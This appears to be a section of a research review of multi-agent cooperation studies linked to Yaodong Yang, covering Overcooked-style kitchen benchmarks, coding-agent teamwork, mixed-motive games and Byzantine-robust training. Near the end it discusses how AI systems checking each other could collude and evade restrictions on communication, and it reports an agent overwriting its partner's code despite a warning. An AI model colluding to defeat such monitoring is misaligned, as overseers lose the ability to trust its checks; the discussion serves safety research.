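*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) tested ProAgent in a more complicated cooking game, in which players chop, grill, wash plates and assemble burritos. The researchers trained 12 partners with different preferences, such as washing plates or avoiding it. The table gives the average over all the partners. GAMMA and TALENTS are the trained agents from the previous section, and BayesBeliefAgent is Goel and colleagues' own.

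| Agent | Open | Ring | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProAgent with GPT-4o | 556 | 248 | 3 |
| ProAgent with GPT-5.2 | 530 | 236 | 3 |
| BayesBeliefAgent with GPT-4o | 1,097 | 467 | 14 |
| GAMMA | 747 | 879 | 55 |
| TALENTS | 904 | 1,064 | 42 |

ProAgent trails the trained agents by a wide margin, and a newer language model doesn't help, but some of the gap may come from how Goel and colleagues adapted it. They write that they kept the original prompts, yet the prompt in their appendix is new and tells the model to think silently and output a single action without any analysis. A hand-written rule supplies the guess about the teammate. In the original ablation, dropping the written analysis and guess cut the score in half.

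They also found that in the Open layout, ProAgent identified its partner's current skill correctly 78% of the time, about as often as BayesBeliefAgent. But in 41% of the decisions where it was right, ProAgent still chose or continued something that didn't fit, such as doing the same job as its partner, compared with 20% for BayesBeliefAgent.

One reason is that this ProAgent makes a new plan only when its current skill finishes, becomes impossible or times out. In the Cramped Room scene, if the teammate had added the third onion just after ProAgent set off to put its dish down, ProAgent would still have put the dish down and then had to pick it up again.

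BayesBeliefAgent can interrupt itself. It keeps a probability for each skill its partner might be carrying out, and updates it with Bayes' rule:

P(skill | moves) ∝ P(skill) × P(moves | skill)

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that its teammate is taking an onion to the pot and a 10% chance that it is going to the counter. The teammate then makes moves that would have a probability of 0.03 if it were heading for the pot and 0.5 if it were heading for the counter. The new probabilities are about 35% for the pot and 65% for the counter. Because the agent was confident (at least 65%) and the moves were very unlikely under its old belief (below 0.04), it stops what it is doing and plans again. To avoid overreacting, it also requires a steady belief and a short gap between interruptions.

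With one group of partners in Open, combining interruption with giving the planner the belief scored 1,533. Interruption alone scored 1,405, and the belief alone scored 1,190. Replanning every ten steps scored 1,490, but needed 43 replans per game instead of two. The standard deviations are above 400, so the exact ranking is unreliable, but ProAgent may struggle partly because it doesn't reconsider its plans often enough.

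### Do newer language models make better teammates?

ProAgent works without conversation. *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds on ProAgent's code to test agents that can talk. Two copies of the same model, a chef and an assistant, work in separate areas and pass things over a shared counter. Only one knows the recipe, so it has to ask the other for help. The 30 recipes are grouped into six levels by how many collaborative actions they need. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

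| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94 | 86 | 68 | 34 | 2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88 | 76 | 56 | 22 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ten people who tried the same tasks were close to perfect at every level. Most of the larger models were better at responding to a request than at making the right request, and they got worse as a task went on. When Sun and colleagues moved a later collaborative action to the start of the recipe, the models did much better on it. So the models had trouble keeping track of their progress through the task, rather than with the actions themselves.

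(The last row also bears on Jing and colleagues' comparison. They ran ProAgent on Qwen2.5-7B, which did far worse here than GPT-3.5. All their language-model agents had the same handicap, but the result doesn't show how ProAgent would compare on a stronger model.)

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 date from 2024. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on programming, where they are much stronger than in kitchens. In each of 652 tasks, two agents add different features to the same software, working on separate copies and messaging each other whenever they like. The researchers then merge the changes and test both features. Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as a single agent that added both features. In a trial on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

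In the version they presented in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues compared agents with human developers under the same constraints. Pairs of human developers solved nine tasks out of ten, and agents solved three. This counts against the objection that splitting closely connected work between two isolated programmers is a bad idea, whoever they are. Even when each agent could build its own feature alone, the best models failed about half the time when working together.

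Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps talking, which reduced conflicts between their edits but didn't raise the success rate. When an agent's first message contained a plan, the edits conflicted 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% otherwise. But agents that agree on who edits which lines can still build features that don't work together. In one case, two agents successfully divided up the lines but never discussed what values their code should use.

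Khatua and colleagues also read through 50 failed attempts to see why they failed. In 26% of them the agents communicated badly, and in 32% an agent didn't do what it had promised. In the largest group, 42%, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if it hadn't. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) gives an example in which one agent warned that adding a certain section would cause a conflict. Its partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part, and overwrote the first agent's code. This is close to what Goel and colleagues found in the kitchen, except that here the agent had been told what its partner was doing.

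## How does this work bear on the safety of AI systems that must cooperate?

Players in Overcooked know what they have to cook, share the same reward and never sabotage each other on purpose. A home robot or a team of software agents can't assume any of this. Yang has co-written papers that drop these assumptions one at a time, and these papers are closer to safety researchers' concerns than the cooking games are.

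### When the agent doesn't know the goal

ProAgent predicts what its partner will do next, but their shared goal of making soup is known from the start. In *From Strangers to Assistants*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) study an assistant that must first find out what its user wants.

Their test, HA-Desire, takes place in a simulated 3D home where GPT-4o plays the user, called Bob. The program gives Bob random levels of five traits, such as thirst and a sweet tooth, and GPT-4o then picks two or four snacks out of ten to suit them. The assistant knows the ten options and how many Bob wants. It can ask him questions, but Bob's prompt forbids him to name the snacks at first, so he drops hints such as "I want something sweet and crunchy". He confirms correct guesses unless the assistant lists too many items at once. (A second task, setting a dinner table, works the same way.)

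There are 45 possible pairs of snacks and 210 possible sets of four. A wrong item subtracts half as much as a right one adds, so in the two-snack version an assistant that brought everything would score −1, compared with a perfect score of 1.

The researchers' own assistant, FAMER, also runs on GPT-4o. After each reply, it notes which items Bob has confirmed, guesses his traits and the remaining items, and ignores objects that don't fit. It reviews what it already knows before asking another question. It spends three episodes with the same Bob and records where it saw useful things, such as juice in the kitchen fridge.

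FAMER scored 1.0 in nearly every episode. Its score fell significantly when the researchers removed either the step that guesses desires or the review before each question. Without the notes on locations, it scored the same but needed more steps. ProAgent was among the weakest baselines, although the researchers gave it a memory and feedback on its choices. It still couldn't ask Bob anything, so its result is better evidence of the value of asking than of how well ProAgent guesses intentions.

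The near-perfect scores call for some caution because GPT-4o both decides which snacks suit a thirsty person and works backwards from the hints. Two copies of one model probably agree on what counts as "refreshing" more often than two people would. Everything Bob could want is also on a short list, and Wang and colleagues ran no trial with real users. Bob's traits, which they call "value attributes", are tastes and needs. An assistant that learns someone wants juice hasn't shown that it would respect their values when that means giving something up.

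### When interests conflict

In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses two classic examples, each with four players on a grid.

In the stag hunt, anyone can catch a hare alone for 1 point, but catching a stag takes at least two hunters, who split 10 points, so going after the stag is worthwhile only if someone else does too. In the snowdrift game, clearing a drift gives every player 6 points but takes 4 from the player who clears it. A lone clearer gets 2 points while the three who wait get 6 each, and if everyone waits, nobody gets any.

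Their method, HOP, keeps a probability for each goal that another player might have. During a game, it updates them with Bayes' rule, as BayesBeliefAgent does in the kitchen. Between games, it adjusts the starting belief:

new starting belief = α × old starting belief + (1 − α) × (1 if the player pursued that goal last time, otherwise 0)

Suppose α is 0.5 and HOP initially assigns an 80% probability to a player hunting stags. The player catches a hare, so HOP starts the next game with that probability at 40%. The player then takes a step that has a probability of 0.1 if the player is hunting a stag and 0.6 if the player is hunting a hare, so HOP lowers its estimate to 10%. To choose its own move, HOP samples goals for the other players according to its beliefs and searches ahead through simulated play. It repeats this with other samples and averages the results.

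Huang and colleagues put one HOP agent with three players of another kind for 2,400 steps and scored the last 600. Of the six kinds of co-player they used, three were learning agents and three followed fixed rules. One of these acted at random, one always cooperated, and one always defected (by hunting hares or leaving the snow alone). In the table, 1 is the reward of a reference agent called the oracle, and 0 is the lowest reward among the methods compared.

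| Game | HOP best or tied for best | With three cooperators | With three defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, one stag | 5 of 6 | HOP 0.74, next best 0.56 | HOP 0.51, best 1.00 |
| Stag hunt, two stags | 6 of 6 | HOP 1.00, next best 1.00 | HOP 0.36, next best 0.31 |
| Snowdrift | 5 of 6 | HOP 0.48, best 0.67 | HOP 0.55, next best 0.38 |

HOP adapts to more kinds of partner than the other methods tested, though it is far from ideal with defectors. The agent that scored 1.00 with defectors in the first stag hunt is an ordinary self-interested learner that already hunted hares, so it didn't need to adapt. PR2, Yang's earlier method, came last or tied for last with three of the six kinds of co-player in the snowdrift game, and the researchers couldn't get it to work in the stag hunt, because hunters leave that game after a catch.

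Four HOP agents playing the snowdrift game together came close to the highest possible average of 30 points each, so self-interested agents that model each other can cooperate. But the scores in the table count only the HOP agent's own reward. When the three other players always clear the snow, a HOP agent usually earns the most by letting them, so a higher score there would mean more freeloading. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a self-interested HOP "may not always align with the best interest of humans". They suggest that it could instead use its skill at inferring goals to serve people. They leave this, and tests with human players, to future work.

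### When a teammate fails or turns hostile

In a Byzantine failure, one part of a system may do anything, and the other parts don't know which one has failed. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) train teams of agents to keep working when a member fails this way. Yang is one of the paper's two corresponding authors.

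They treat the problem as a Bayesian game, in which players don't know each other's type. Here the type θ records which agent is faulty. V(θ) is the reward the team can expect, and H is what an agent has seen so far. Earlier defences, on their account, choose the strategy that maximises

E[worst-case V(θ)], with θ drawn from p(θ)

while the new one maximises

E[worst-case V(θ)], with θ drawn from p(θ | H)

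An agent trained in the older way treats every teammate as a possible traitor and tends to become overcautious. With the new method, the agent works out which teammate is behaving oddly, guards against that one and keeps cooperating with the others. Li, Guo and colleagues prove that the new strategy does at least as well as the old one in the long run, because the agent's belief about its teammates eventually becomes correct. In practice, a neural network estimates this belief, and a game may end before the belief is correct.

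They tested the defence in a small matrix game, a food-gathering game and a StarCraft battle of four units against three. Even with the most harmful teammate they could train, their agents came close to the best achievable score and did about as well as agents that were told which teammate was harmful. In StarCraft, some older methods let a harmful unit lure two others away from the fight, which left the last one facing three opponents. Averaged over many kinds of disturbance, the defence beat the baselines by 5.81%, 5.88% and 25.45% in the three games. In normal play, the team performed on par with MAPPO, a standard method with no defence. The experiments assume one harmful agent per game, which stays harmful throughout.

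A later paper, *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), gives a less encouraging picture of such defences. Li, Mao and colleagues, with Yang again a corresponding author, ran 82,620 experiments on simulated robot hands, drone swarms, traffic lights and power grids. They distinguish robustness, how well a team performs during a disturbance, from resilience, how well it recovers afterwards. A power grid needs robustness to cope with noisy sensors and resilience to recover from an earthquake.

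Training a team to cooperate better also made it more robust to mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances became severe. Robustness to one kind of disturbance did not carry over to another. For example, a team that coped with slightly wrong actions by all its members could still fail when one member received false observations.

This contradicts a claim in the earlier paper. Li, Guo and colleagues reported that their defence also withstood false observations, reasoning that these do harm only by changing what an agent does, which the defence already covers. Li, Mao and colleagues cite the same method as an example of a defence that is still vulnerable to false observations. The two papers have the same first author, and Yang is an author of both. The later paper's results come from many more tasks, so it seems safer to assume that a defence covers only the disturbances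 it has been tested against.

Li, Mao and colleagues also found that choosing the best ordinary training settings for each task raised cooperation by 52.60%, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34% on average. Some of that gain may come from choosing the settings after seeing the results, although the settings also helped a separate defence method. The common practice of having all agents share a single network often did harm, since whatever fools one agent may then fool them all.

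### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways groups of AI systems can fail by the agents' objectives and whether people want them to cooperate. The last column of the table shows where the papers Yang co-wrote fit.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Yang's co-authored work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents want the same thing, but their actions don't fit together | Models tuned to US and Indian driving rules failed to clear a path for emergency vehicles in 31 of 40 simulations, against 2 of 40 for untuned models | PR2, ProAgent, FAMER |
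| Conflict | Agents with partly different goals miss an outcome that would be better for some and worse for none | Language models had to share fisheries and pastures, and even the best avoided collapse only 54% of the time | HOP |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where people don't want them to | Petrol stations in Germany adopted pricing algorithms, and margins rose 28% where two stations competed | None of the papers above |

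The driving example poses the same coordination problem as the lever game, but with ambulances. The table has no separate row for hostile teammates because Hammond and colleagues treat them as a security problem that can lead to any of the three failures.

They expect miscoordination to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about each other, while conflict and collusion may get worse. If they are right, much of the research on cooperating with strangers addresses the failure most likely to fade by itself, and conflict and collusion deserve a growing share of the effort. Of Yang's papers discussed here, only HOP deals with either. Miscoordination hasn't faded yet, judging by the 2026 programming tests in which pairs of agents did worse than one agent alone.

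Hammond and colleagues also argue that aligning each system with its own user isn't enough. Two assistants can each serve their user faithfully and still wreck something both users need, as the fishery models did.

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) make the case for working on cooperation anyway in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They define the field as research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare, and they name four abilities it needs: understanding others, communicating, making credible commitments and building institutions. They also set out the main objection, which is that a group that cooperates better can do more harm to outsiders, as when sellers fix prices. The same abilities also help agents coerce others, because understanding what someone wants reveals where they are weak, and an agent that can make a believable promise can also make a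 believable threat.

Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to do more good than harm. They argue that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, while gains in coercive skill largely cancel out, much as two chess players who both train end up evenly matched. They add that in biology and history, larger cooperative groups have tended to win out over smaller, predatory ones.

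The hypothesis assumes that cooperative ability is "widely shared". If AI systems become better at cooperating with each other but the people supervising them don't, the effects don't cancel out. This matters because many safety proposals use one AI system to check another. Hammond and colleagues point out that these schemes fail if the two systems collude, and that few researchers have tested how robust the schemes are.

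Collusion may be harder to prevent than some researchers think. They expect that measures such as restricting how the systems communicate would easily stop it, but agents trained for zero-shot coordination may not need to communicate at all. This is an inference that none of Yang's papers above tests. The Bayesian defence wouldn't help either, because it looks for an agent that hurts its own team, whereas colluding agents help each other at the expense of people outside the team.

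### What the alignment papers say about cooperation

Yang's writing on alignment touches on cooperation in several places, always with co-authors, so none of it can be taken as his personal view.

*AI Alignment*, a 2023 survey by Ji, Qiu and colleagues, including Yang, treats cooperative training as part of alignment. It covers games with shared rewards, mixed-motive games and zero-shot coordination. They write that strangers manage to cooperate and "we hope that AI systems can do the same". That hope isn't evidence that an agent trained to cooperate in games will be safe outside them. The survey, a version of which appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2026, also relays a proposal that the field should move to more realistic settings, with many people and many AI agents of different kinds. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey by another group, describes work of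 this kind as scattered across research communities.

Another joint paper, Zhang, Bai and colleagues' *Roadmap on Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment and Governance in Sociotechnical Systems* (2024), concerns a different route to cooperation. Rules are incentive-compatible if each participant does best by behaving honestly or as the designer intended. For instance, in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, nobody gains by bidding more or less than the item is worth to them.

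The snowdrift game shows why this might matter for safety. HOP takes the rules as given and adapts to selfish players. If the rules instead made each of the three players who wait give 1 point to the one who clears the drift, all four would end up with 5 points, and waiting would no longer score higher than clearing. The players wouldn't need to be kind, but someone would have to be able to enforce the transfer. Yang and three of his HOP co-authors have since worked on designing such rules, in a 2025 paper that dblp lists as *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*.

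The boldest claims come from Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, first released as *Redefining Superalignment*. Yang is the fifth of 16 authors on the first version. They argue that a superintelligent AI would have no logical reason to keep conventional human values, and would be able and willing to improve on them. They conclude that people should work out new values together with such systems and be ready to change their own. The proposal applies only to AI at or above human level, since weaker systems couldn't help design the values.

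None of the experiments above supports that argument. FAMER adapts to a user whose traits stay fixed, and HOP adapts to players whose goals it can infer from their moves. The people and the AI don't negotiate over what is worth wanting in either case. The proposal also faces the problem Dafoe and colleagues raise about coercion. An AI with bad aims would help set the standards people use to judge it, and if it were much more capable than they are, they might find it hard to tell persuasion from manipulation.
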